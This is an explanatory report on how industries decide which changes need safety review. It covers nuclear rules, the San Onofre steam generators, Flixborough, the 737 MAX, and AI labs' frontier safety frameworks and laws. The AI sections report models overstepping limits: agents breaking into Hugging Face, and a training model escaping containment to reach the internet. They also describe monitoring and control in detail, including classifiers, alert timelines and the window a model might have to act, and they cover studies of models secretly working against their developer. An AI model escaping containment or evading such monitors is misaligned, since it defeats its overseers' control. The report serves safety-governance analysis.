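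The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's expert advisers, gives the limits. A change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, and less than 5 in 100 million to the yearly chance of a large, early release of radioactivity. The plant's total risk would also have to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large release. These limits on total risk address gradual increases that a limit on single changes would miss. For example, a hundred changes, each just under the core damage limit, would add up to nearly half of the total allowed.

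The proposal would also let plants adopt some new calculation methods without approval of each one, if they follow an approved programme for checking their models. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC argues that the current rule can force a plant to seek an amendment merely because it has a better method than the one in its safety report.

This would make the screening of changes depend more heavily on the quality of each plant's risk model. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised this issue but noted that the industry now has decades of experience with such models. It broadly supported the whole package but warned that removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new safety vulnerabilities. In a set of slides, the NRC asked for views on whether its changes to 10 CFR 50.59 would work at plants with digital systems. That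 is a fair question, because software often fails through design errors, whose frequency is hard to estimate.

The public could comment until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC's chairman told Power Magazine that he expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

### Grading a change by what could go wrong

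British nuclear operators first consider how much harm a change could do if they got it wrong. Licence Condition 22, one of the standard conditions in every nuclear site licence, covers modifications and experiments that may affect safety. It requires the operator to classify them by safety significance, justify their safety in writing and, where appropriate, divide the work into stages. The regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, can require the operator to obtain its consent before starting or moving to the next stage, and can order the operator to stop.

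Operators write their own categorisation schemes, typically with about four levels, because the condition does not prescribe the categories. They assign each proposal a level by considering what could happen if it were badly conceived or carried out. A modification that could lead to a serious release of radioactivity would go in the highest category, however confident its designers were, and would normally need the most independent scrutiny and the regulator's agreement. A change that could do little harm even if everyone involved made mistakes can go through a much shorter process inside the company.

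This matters when an analysis contains an error. Under 10 CFR 50.59, an operator uses its analysis of the new design to show that risk would hardly increase, so an error can lead it to the wrong decision about whether the NRC should see the change. An operator using the British method chooses the category without assuming that the analysis is right, so an error in the design calculations is less likely to reduce the scrutiny they receive.

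The British method requires more review effort for changes that are potentially serious but well understood. Replacing a critical valve with a better one might receive a high category because a botched installation could be dangerous. The method also relies on someone foreseeing how a change could cause harm. An engineer who sees no way for a new component to damage the cooling system may give it a low category, and the people who would have spotted the danger may never see the proposal.

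Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear organisation, is closer to the British approach. In its safety guide on modifications to nuclear power plants, revised in 2022, the IAEA recommends that operators initially assess the safety of each proposal, categorise it by its importance to safety, and match the depth of the later assessment and the regulator's involvement to the category. The guidance covers software, procedures and operating limits as well as equipment. The IAEA also advises plants to limit the number and duration of temporary modifications. Staff can easily forget that an arrangement was meant to be temporary, or overlook how several of them affect one another.

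The IAEA includes changes to the organisation that runs the plant among those to review. Britain covers these under a separate condition, Licence Condition 36, which requires operators to also classify changes in structure and resources by their possible effect on safety. A British operator that wanted to halve its maintenance team would have to consider the safety effects, even if it changed no equipment. By contrast, the NRC excludes reporting relationships and job titles from 10 CFR 50.59, partly because other rules cover many of those details.

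The United States also has a way to correct safety labels that are poor guides to risk. Plants traditionally call equipment "safety-related" if it must work in a set of standard accidents, and this equipment has to meet special requirements for quality and testing. Under 10 CFR 50.69, a voluntary rule that the NRC adopted in 2004, a plant can use risk assessment and a panel of experts to reclassify equipment by how much it contributes to safety. This gives four groups, safety-related or not and of high or low significance. The plant can drop many of the special requirements for a safety-related valve that hardly affects risk, while an ordinary pump that turns out to be important gets more attention. A plant that adopts the rule has to do a good deal of analysis first.

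### The San Onofre steam generators

Southern California Edison, the operator of the San Onofre nuclear station in California, followed 10 CFR 50.59 and still installed a faulty design. It needed to replace the ageing steam generators in the station's two working reactors, Units 2 and 3. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of narrow tubes and boils separate water outside them. The tube walls keep the radioactive water away from the steam that drives the turbine. If a tube bursts, radioactivity can bypass the containment building and escape.

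Edison ordered new generators from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to fit in the same space and do the same job, and presented the project as largely a like-for-like replacement. But each new generator had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350. The tubes were made of a different alloy and had different supports, and the designers had removed a supporting cylinder from the centre.

Steam generators have a design function, so Edison could not screen out the whole project. It compared the replacement with the eight criteria and concluded that none required the NRC's approval. It asked the agency to amend some technical specifications to suit the new equipment, and the agency agreed. But the NRC never considered the replacement as a whole in an application for a licence amendment.

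Unit 3 restarted with its new generators in early 2011. Less than a year later, on 31 January 2012, a tube leaked and the operators shut the reactor down. Very little radioactivity escaped. Inspectors found that tubes had been rubbing against each other and wearing thin, and eight tubes failed pressure tests. Unit 2, already shut down for refuelling, had the same kind of wear in only a couple of tubes. Neither reactor ran again, and Edison announced in June 2013 that it would close both permanently.

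An NRC inspection team reported in July 2012 that Mitsubishi's computer model had underestimated how fast steam and water would flow past the tubes. At the true speeds, the flow could make the tubes vibrate in a direction in which their supports did little to hold them. The team thought Edison had properly reviewed the main design changes under 10 CFR 50.59, but left open whether the company had dealt correctly with changes in its calculation methods. In 2013, the NRC faulted Edison for failing to make sure the design was adequate.

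The NRC's Inspector General, whose office investigates the agency itself, was more critical in an October 2014 report. In 2009, NRC inspectors had looked at Edison's paperwork for the replacement. The Inspector General found that they had missed an opportunity to identify weaknesses in it, and that the agency could not be sure Edison had been right to proceed without an amendment.

A different screening answer probably would not have caught the fault. Edison had already accepted that the generators needed an evaluation. That evaluation relied on calculations that showed the tubes to be stable, so it gave no reason to expect more tube failures. If Edison had applied for an amendment, the NRC's reviewers would have received the same results. They might have concentrated on how the plant would behave if a tube burst, a standard accident in the safety report, and never rebuilt the supplier's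 model of the flow around the tubes.

An amendment would at least have given reviewers the chance to find the problem. After the leak, the NRC's team analysed the flow with a different computer program and found higher speeds than Mitsubishi had predicted. An independent calculation before installation could have exposed the problem, but someone would have had to decide that the supplier's model needed checking. The British method would surely have put the generators in a high category because of the harm a bad design could do, making such a check more likely.

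Mitsubishi's investigation suggests that the approval process may have affected the design as well. Its engineers had noticed that the mixture around some of the tubes would contain an unusually high proportion of steam, and they considered changing the design to reduce it. They recorded several drawbacks, including that such changes could make the generators harder to justify under 10 CFR 50.59. They also had technical reasons for keeping the design, and Edison denied that it would ever have knowingly installed unsafe equipment. Still, the case gives some support both to the Nuclear Energy Institute's complaint that the burden of an amendment can discourage useful changes and to the opposite worry, that people will shape a project to stay below the threshold for review.

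### Chemical plants and replacement in kind

On 1 June 1974, an explosion at the Nypro chemical plant near Flixborough, in the north of England, killed 28 people. The plant made an ingredient of nylon by passing hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, through a row of six reactors. Two months before the explosion, staff had found a crack in the fifth reactor. They removed that reactor and connected the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe so that production could continue.

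The two openings were at different heights, so the pipe had a bend at each end. Flexible bellows connected it to the reactors, and scaffolding supported it. Its designers drew it full-size in chalk on the workshop floor. They checked that the pipe was large enough for the flow and strong enough as a straight pipe, but nobody calculated how the pressure would push on the bent assembly or whether the bellows could take the strain. The official inquiry concluded that the pipe had given way and released the cloud of vapour that exploded, although some engineers have since argued for other causes.

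The plant's works engineer had left earlier that year, and the company had not replaced him. None of the people who built the bypass had the expertise to see that it was a serious piece of mechanical design. They were focused on restarting the plant and seem to have regarded the pipe as a plumbing job. The inquiry recommended that companies design, build and test modifications to the same standard as the original plant.

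Flixborough became the standard argument for what the chemical industry calls management of change, a procedure for reviewing alterations before anyone makes them. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required it since 1992 at plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals, under a regulation numbered 1910.119. Before a change to the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the company must consider:

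- the technical basis for the change;
- its effect on safety and health;
- any alterations to operating procedures;
- how long the change will last;
- who has to authorise it.

The company must also train the affected workers before the altered process starts. A temporary bypass would need review under these rules. Somebody would have had to write down the technical basis for the pipe, and might have noticed that a calculation was missing.

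OSHA does not require a review for a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Without this exemption, a plant would have to review even the replacement of a worn valve or gasket with an identical one.

The exemption depends on a complete specification. If the specification gives a valve's size and pressure rating but omits the material of its seal, a replacement with a seal that dissolves in the process fluid could pass as "in kind". The plant's engineers may also have forgotten why their predecessors chose a material, or never written the reason down. The NRC's pump bearings pose a similar problem, but the NRC's rule requires the operator to consider how an undescribed part affects a described function. A chemical company that compares a replacement only with an incomplete specification may not consider such effects.

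San Onofre is a difficult case for both industries' rules on which changes to review. Its new steam generators failed because of a new arrangement of tubes and supports, although they were meant to match the old ones in fit and function. Someone reading the specification quickly could have called them equivalent. The larger and more complicated an item is, the more its replacement can differ from it while still doing the same job.

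### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers classify the possible failures of a system by how much harm they could do. The main American grades are minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and the more serious a failure would be, the less likely designers must make it. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. The classification therefore determines how much backup equipment the system has and how closely people examine it.

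Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to the 737 MAX because its larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, it operated only in unusual manoeuvres at high speed, when sensors detected both a steep angle to the airflow and a strong acceleration. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to recognise and correct the movement quickly.

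Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS in 2016 to provide it. Boeing removed the acceleration condition because low-speed manoeuvres do not produce such strong forces. The software now needed to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit, to have enough effect. MCAS could also activate again after a pilot corrected the movement.

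Boeing considered whether the low-speed version changed the hazard but kept the old classification. Its assessment did not properly deal with a faulty sensor that would trigger the software repeatedly while setting off several other cockpit warnings. The *Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that the safety assessment Boeing had given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still contained the 0.6-degree figure, and that some of the agency's engineers did not know of the higher one. Later that year, an international panel of aviation regulators found that MCAS had never been evaluated as a complete, integrated function in the documents submitted to the FAA.

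The software, MCAS, read the aircraft's angle from one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused it to force the noses of two aircraft down repeatedly, and the crashes killed 346 people. Pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA may have made the weakness harder to correct, but the software's classification had also not been updated when the design changed.

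The original rating was defensible for the original software, but the revised version could move the stabiliser much further, in more common conditions and on less evidence that anything was wrong. Those changes were a good reason to rate the software again from scratch, without assuming that a modest update needed only a modest review. A company that classifies a system only once, at the proposal stage, can miss the point at which a series of reasonable revisions turns it into a different system.

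### Where the first answer can go wrong

All of these industries let the organisation that wants a change make the first judgement about it. The better schemes limit that discretion with a more definite test than whether the change feels like a safety matter. American nuclear engineers have to consider how the change affects a described function, and British ones the harm a mistake could cause.

An engineer can still get either judgement wrong. At an American plant, the weakest point is probably the decision to screen out a change, because the NRC receives no summary of it. NRC inspectors can sample the plant's screening records, but the sample may not include a dangerous change. A British operator has a similar problem with changes in the lowest category. At a chemical plant, the decision may leave no record at all for an auditor to examine, because a fitter who believes that a replacement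 part is identical has no reason to fill in a form.

When a nuclear plant evaluates a change and decides that it does not need a licence amendment, the NRC requires the plant to give its reasons in writing. This makes it a little harder for a plant to approve its own changes, because someone else can disagree with the reasons. Reasons are easier to check when they are specific, such as "the new bearings have the same load rating and temperature limit as the old ones", which an inspector can compare with the manufacturer's data. "No effect on safety" gives the inspector almost nothing to check.

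However, written reasons would have exposed the error at San Onofre only if someone had also tested the calculation behind them. For MCAS, Boeing needed a rule requiring it to reconsider the classification whenever the software gained authority or lost one of the conditions that limited it. Engineers could have written such a rule in advance, because both changes were visible in the design well before the first crash.

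## Which changes do AI labs now put under safety review?

AI labs commit most clearly to reviewing new models before release. They usually reassess an existing model only if they judge that a change has made it materially more capable or riskier. Few have published any rule for reviewing an edited system prompt or a new test environment. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI extended its checks beyond public release to cover training and its own staff's use of its models.

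### OpenAI's capability thresholds

Most labs build their rules around capability thresholds. A lab describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, tests its most advanced models for that ability, and adds safeguards if a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (second version, April 2025) has two main thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches High before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also reduce the risks during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

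Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold for which the company has not already assessed its safeguards. This includes new frontier models, agents for internal use that substantially advance what AI can do, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. Small updates also count if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, though discovering such a gain requires testing the update.

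In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. The new framework covers four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It applies to models OpenAI has released, and to internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

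Before a release, OpenAI tests for signs that a model has reached a new tier of risk. It may follow these tests with expert red-teaming or outside evaluations. If it accepts the remaining risk, it writes down why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold.

For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update this assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the reasoning has been materially undermined. It gives three examples:

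- further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities;
- the way people use the model, or its integration into OpenAI's systems, materially increases the risk;
- a serious incident occurs.

OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the assessments of its most capable models. It will not update an assessment if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's rules. Between full assessments it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model.

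Most of these triggers apply only if someone judges a change to be material, and they cover only the most severe harms. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was far below any weapons or cyberattack threshold, so a similar update would probably not trigger a new assessment under the May framework. OpenAI's separate 2025 promise to approve a model's behaviour before each launch is more relevant to that kind of failure.

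### Monitoring every risky run

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, one of its recent models. The rule applies whether or not anyone has judged a change to be important. OpenAI had decided on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities, and from then on it also required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools for any other purpose.

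Monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

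OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if everyone meets these targets, a model could have up to about an hour to act after the system first detects a problem.

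OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers (the computing power used to run the model and produce its output). The figure varies a good deal between workloads, and the company has not published the measurements behind it. The percentage increase is smaller for a whole training run, because adjusting the model's weights also takes computing power.

The 20% figure also excludes delays. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on work that could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. This was close to a review of everything, but it was an emergency response, and OpenAI did not promise to repeat it for later changes. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments.

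Unlike a safety review, monitoring begins once the activity is under way. It can limit the damage from an experiment that nobody examined beforehand, and it uses computing power rather than experts' time. However, the Sol threshold still works as a safety label, because the August rule does not cover a less capable model with an unusually dangerous set of tools.

By October, OpenAI was monitoring all of its frontier reinforcement learning and evaluations, and internal use of its coding agent Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When the company replayed the record of the Hugging Face incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment.

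The system had an unplanned test on 20 September, when a model in training used a misconfigured part of the network to reach the internet. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This incident is better evidence about the monitors than the replay, because OpenAI could not have tuned them to it in advance. It also showed that the network still had a flaw after weeks of work to secure it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

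### The September guidelines on safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration. It doubted that AI developers could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve.

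The guidelines begin with the training data and the graders, the programs that score a model's answers. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that both people and AI agents check the data. It also recommends adjusting the graders so that a model loses points for exploiting a flaw in its task, and not showing them the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors. OpenAI also advises developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set levels at which this would block further progress.

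OpenAI recommends testing containment by using saved copies of models from frontier runs to attack the training environment. It would require a safety analysis before each test, which is a sensible precaution after the ExploitGym runs. The tests should cover every service the model could reach, even a store of saved web pages. During the run, a live monitoring system should alert someone on call and be able to pause the model automatically. Developers should store transcripts where nobody can alter them.

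Before the run begins, staff would imagine that it has gone badly and explain why (a pre-mortem), and senior leaders would have to approve the run. The blogger thezvi lists these steps in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, along with audits, the ability to roll back a model, and an account of the remaining risks. After an incident, developers would look for the root cause and publish their findings. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for example to generate data or grade another model. Otherwise, a model's errors could pass to its successors even after the company withdrew it.

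thezvi praised the list but doubted that completing all of it would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. This would affect which changes get a second look. A training run in which a model tried to escape 50 times and failed would otherwise produce no incident to investigate.

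OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later changes to a model already in use inside or outside the company. In September, OpenAI was already putting some of the guidelines into practice, but much of the text describes what labs should do, and the company was still writing the framework that would turn it into rules.

### A review before each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. The review assesses both the model and its safeguards, including whether the safeguards together are sufficient for what the model can do and access.

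The risks change from stage to stage. In research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it is less sure how the model will behave, and it now believes frontier training should have no live internet access. Once employees start using the model for practical work, it may gain access to the internet and to the company's messages and code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software. It now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

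The November rules cover much of the internal use that the May framework did not. They would have required monitoring during the training and testing of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face activity, and a review before employees could use the model for ordinary work.

OpenAI has described a review for moving a model between stages, but most changes happen within a stage. Suppose employees are already using an approved model, and an engineer gives it permission to edit the company's payroll records. The model is still in the internal deployment stage. OpenAI did not explain whether the new permission would need a fresh review, though monitors would watch what the model did with it.

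A review before internal deployment can also miss faults that appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Employees found these problems before the public could, but only after the company had begun using the model.

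OpenAI promised in August to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together. It does not seem to have published a new version by early November. Its list of safety announcements, *Safety*, shows none between 7 October and 9 November. On 5 November OpenAI was still using its safety framework, under which it rated a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, "Critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The company's rules in late 2026 were therefore spread across a framework from 2025, a legal document from May and a series of posts.

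Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed requiring all labs to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. It suggested basing the levels partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A trigger based on perplexity alone could therefore miss a post-training update that made a model much better at planning a cyberattack. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests. It left open who would enforce the levels.

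### The other four labs

Anthropic replaced most of its fixed triggers in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it has to explain how the new model affects the analysis. A model used only inside the company can also require an update if it adds significant risks.

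Unlike a rule that reacts to single changes, regular reports can take account of many small updates that nobody thought important alone. But they are poorly suited to stopping a change, since the model may have been in use for months when the next report appears. Anthropic has added a check before internal use in at least one case. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before staff could use an early version widely, the first such review the company had arranged.

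Google DeepMind's rules, in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, are closer to OpenAI's. The company assesses a frontier model before its first external release and reassesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. If a model reaches a threshold the company calls a critical capability level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before release. It has extended this review to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

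Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework focuses on whether a frontier model could enable a catastrophe through cyberattacks or through chemical or biological weapons. Meta would restrict a high-risk model to a small research team and stop developing one whose critical risk it could not reduce. In 2026, Meta revised the framework and renamed it the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, relies on numerical tests. A model has to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, for example about biological weapons, and lie in fewer than half of the cases in a test of honesty. A number is harder to argue with than a judgement about whether a change is "material", but xAI's numbers apply only to what the tests measure. The company is unusual in having promised a review of every change to its system prompt, after an employee altered Grok's in May 2025.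 It did not specify that the reviewers would look for safety problems.

The table compares these published commitments. "Required" means the company has promised a check for every change of that kind, at least for its frontier models. "Conditional" means the check depends on a threshold, a judgement or the circumstances. "Not stated" means the document sets no specific trigger, though staff may still review such changes. Each entry comes from the document in the first row unless the cell names another. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on their 2025 documents, so later revisions may differ.

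| Kind of change | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Risk Management Framework, 2025 |
| New model | Required: OpenAI, November 2026 | Conditional | Required | Required | Required |
| Post-training update | Conditional: OpenAI, May 2026 | Conditional | Conditional | Not stated | Not stated |
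| System prompt | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Required: xAI's statement of May 2025 |
| New tool or permission | Conditional | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Training environment | Conditional, as a guideline: OpenAI, September 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Evaluation set-up | Not stated, but monitoring required above a capability level: OpenAI, August 2026 | Conditional, for partners' cyber tests: Anthropic's 2026 account of its incidents | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
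| Internal deployment | Required: OpenAI, November 2026 | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Not stated |
| Safeguard or monitor | Conditional, at a change of stage: OpenAI, November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The labs' rules are least developed for several of the kinds of change that caused problems in 2025 and 2026. System prompts were involved in Grok's failures, and test environments were involved in the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. A capability threshold is a poor trigger for reviewing such changes because they don't alter the model's abilities. For example, disconnecting a monitor can make a model more dangerous to run without making it any better at hacking.

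Anthropic vets its training environments, but its entry in the table is "not stated" because it has not published a rule requiring vetting before an environment is used. The other labs may have similar unpublished practices.

### What the law requires after a change

The Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 contains the most detailed legal triggers for safety review. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to meet the Act's requirements by other means.

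Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and update it if they have reasonable grounds to think that the explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities or behaviour, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computing power for each answer;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
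- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- new evidence that undermines the tests or the safeguards.

The Code is broader here than OpenAI's summary in its May framework, which leaves out new tools and near misses. Under the Code, a company that deliberately makes a change requiring an updated report must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before offering the changed model on the market.

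Under the Code, a new tool could require a review even if the model's weights stayed the same, but the company decides whether the change is material. It could reasonably skip the review after adding a calculator to a chatbot, but probably not after adding unrestricted access to a computer.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk in the report. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough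 to require a new report.

In its May framework, OpenAI lists triggers for updating a report on models covered by the EU's AI Act, but gives no separate test for a substantial modification under California's law. It may apply the European test in both places, though it does not say so.

SB 53 sets stronger requirements for internal use. A large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it handles the risk that such a model evades oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These duties apply even if a lab's older documents hardly mention internal deployment.

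New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including on modified models and internal use. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The most obvious difference is the deadline for reporting a serious safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and normally 15 days in California.

Both states largely require a company to publish its own rules and follow them, and neither prescribes a list of changes to review. California can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives published promises some force, but it may also discourage companies from making precise ones, because "we may run lighter tests" is much easier to defend legally than "we test every update".

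### Who decides that a change needs no review

In each of these schemes, the company itself decides whether a change triggers a review. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework and recommends safeguards. The company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. But OpenAI wrote in November only that the findings at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group. It did not say who would look at an ordinary update first and decide whether to bring it to the group.

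It is also unclear how many specialists are available to make that decision. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

A company can also interpret its own trigger more narrowly than others do. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, which the group thought required extra safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

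None of the five labs has published a rule requiring staff to record every decision not to review a change, or requiring anyone to check a sample of those decisions later. OpenAI records its reasons for accepting a model's risks, which a later reviewer could check against an updated model. It has not promised to record why those reasons still hold after a particular update. The audits in its September guidelines could cover such decisions if OpenAI chose. By comparison, American nuclear plants must keep written reasons when they evaluate a change and proceed without the regulator's approval.

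Outsiders mostly see the changes that a lab decided to assess. In October, OpenAI published safety pages for updated versions of its Sol and Luna models and for a new model called GPT-6.1 Terra. The number of updates it released without such an assessment is not public.

### What outsiders have confirmed

Nearly everything known about OpenAI's new rules comes from OpenAI. The company measured the 20% overhead of monitoring and the speed of its alerts, and it ran the replay of the Hugging Face incident itself. In November, OpenAI described a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. Outsiders have not confirmed these figures.

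On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that study AI systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, their first assessments concern models during training and internal use. Depending on the task, the assessors can see saved versions of models, source code, training data and the monitoring systems.

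Apollo is due to spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Among other things, it will examine whether training encouraged such behaviour and whether any model has attempted it during internal use. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details, but not to remove findings because they are unfavourable.

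These reports could provide a far better test of OpenAI's claims about its monitors than a company blog post can, but they may provide less information about which changes escape review. Apollo can find that the monitors work well on the runs it examines without learning whether an engineer changed a prompt or opened a network connection that nobody had thought to check. To learn that, an assessor would need a list of all the changes made over some period, including those staff had labelled harmless, and the freedom to choose which to examine.

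## Should a lab review every change or only those labelled safety-relevant?

The AI failures of 2025 and 2026 give labs a reason to review every change. Old instructions in Grok's code, a network setting in Anthropic's tests and a routine evaluation at OpenAI all caused damage, and each probably looked too ordinary to need a safety review. If every change went to a reviewer, nobody would have to guess in advance which ones mattered.

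Reviewing every change would also remove the temptation to design a project to stay below the threshold for review, a temptation that may have affected the design of San Onofre's steam generators. Reviewers might also notice when two teams were altering the same safeguard in the same week.

The best argument for reviewing only labelled changes is that a specialist can then spend a whole day on each, rerunning the team's tests and questioning its engineers. Engineers who have to wait for approval of trivial edits may also treat review as paperwork or look for ways round it. The NRC narrowed 10 CFR 50.59 in 1999 after complaints that it caught too many minor changes.

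A lab could instead screen every change and fully review only some of them. If the screener came from outside the team that made the change, the team could not exempt its own work, and the specialists who do the full reviews would still have time to study the changes sent to them.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists proportionality and comprehensiveness among the principles of risk management. A lab with a fixed number of reviewers must give up some of one to get more of the other.

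### A model with invented numbers

A simple formula makes the trade-off easier to see:

harmful changes caught = H × r × d(t)

H is the number of harmful changes, r is the share of them that reach a full review, and d(t) is the chance that a review lasting t hours finds the fault. Suppose a lab makes 1,000 changes a month, 10 of them harmful, and its reviewers have 400 hours. These numbers, and the values of r and d in the table, are invented to show how the choices affect one another.

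| | Review everything | Review labelled changes | Screen everything, review some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on screening | None | None | 5 minutes each, 83 hours in all |
| Number of full reviews | 1,000 | 50 | 60 |
| Time for each full review | 24 minutes | 8 hours | About 5.3 hours |
| Share of harmful changes reviewed (r) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
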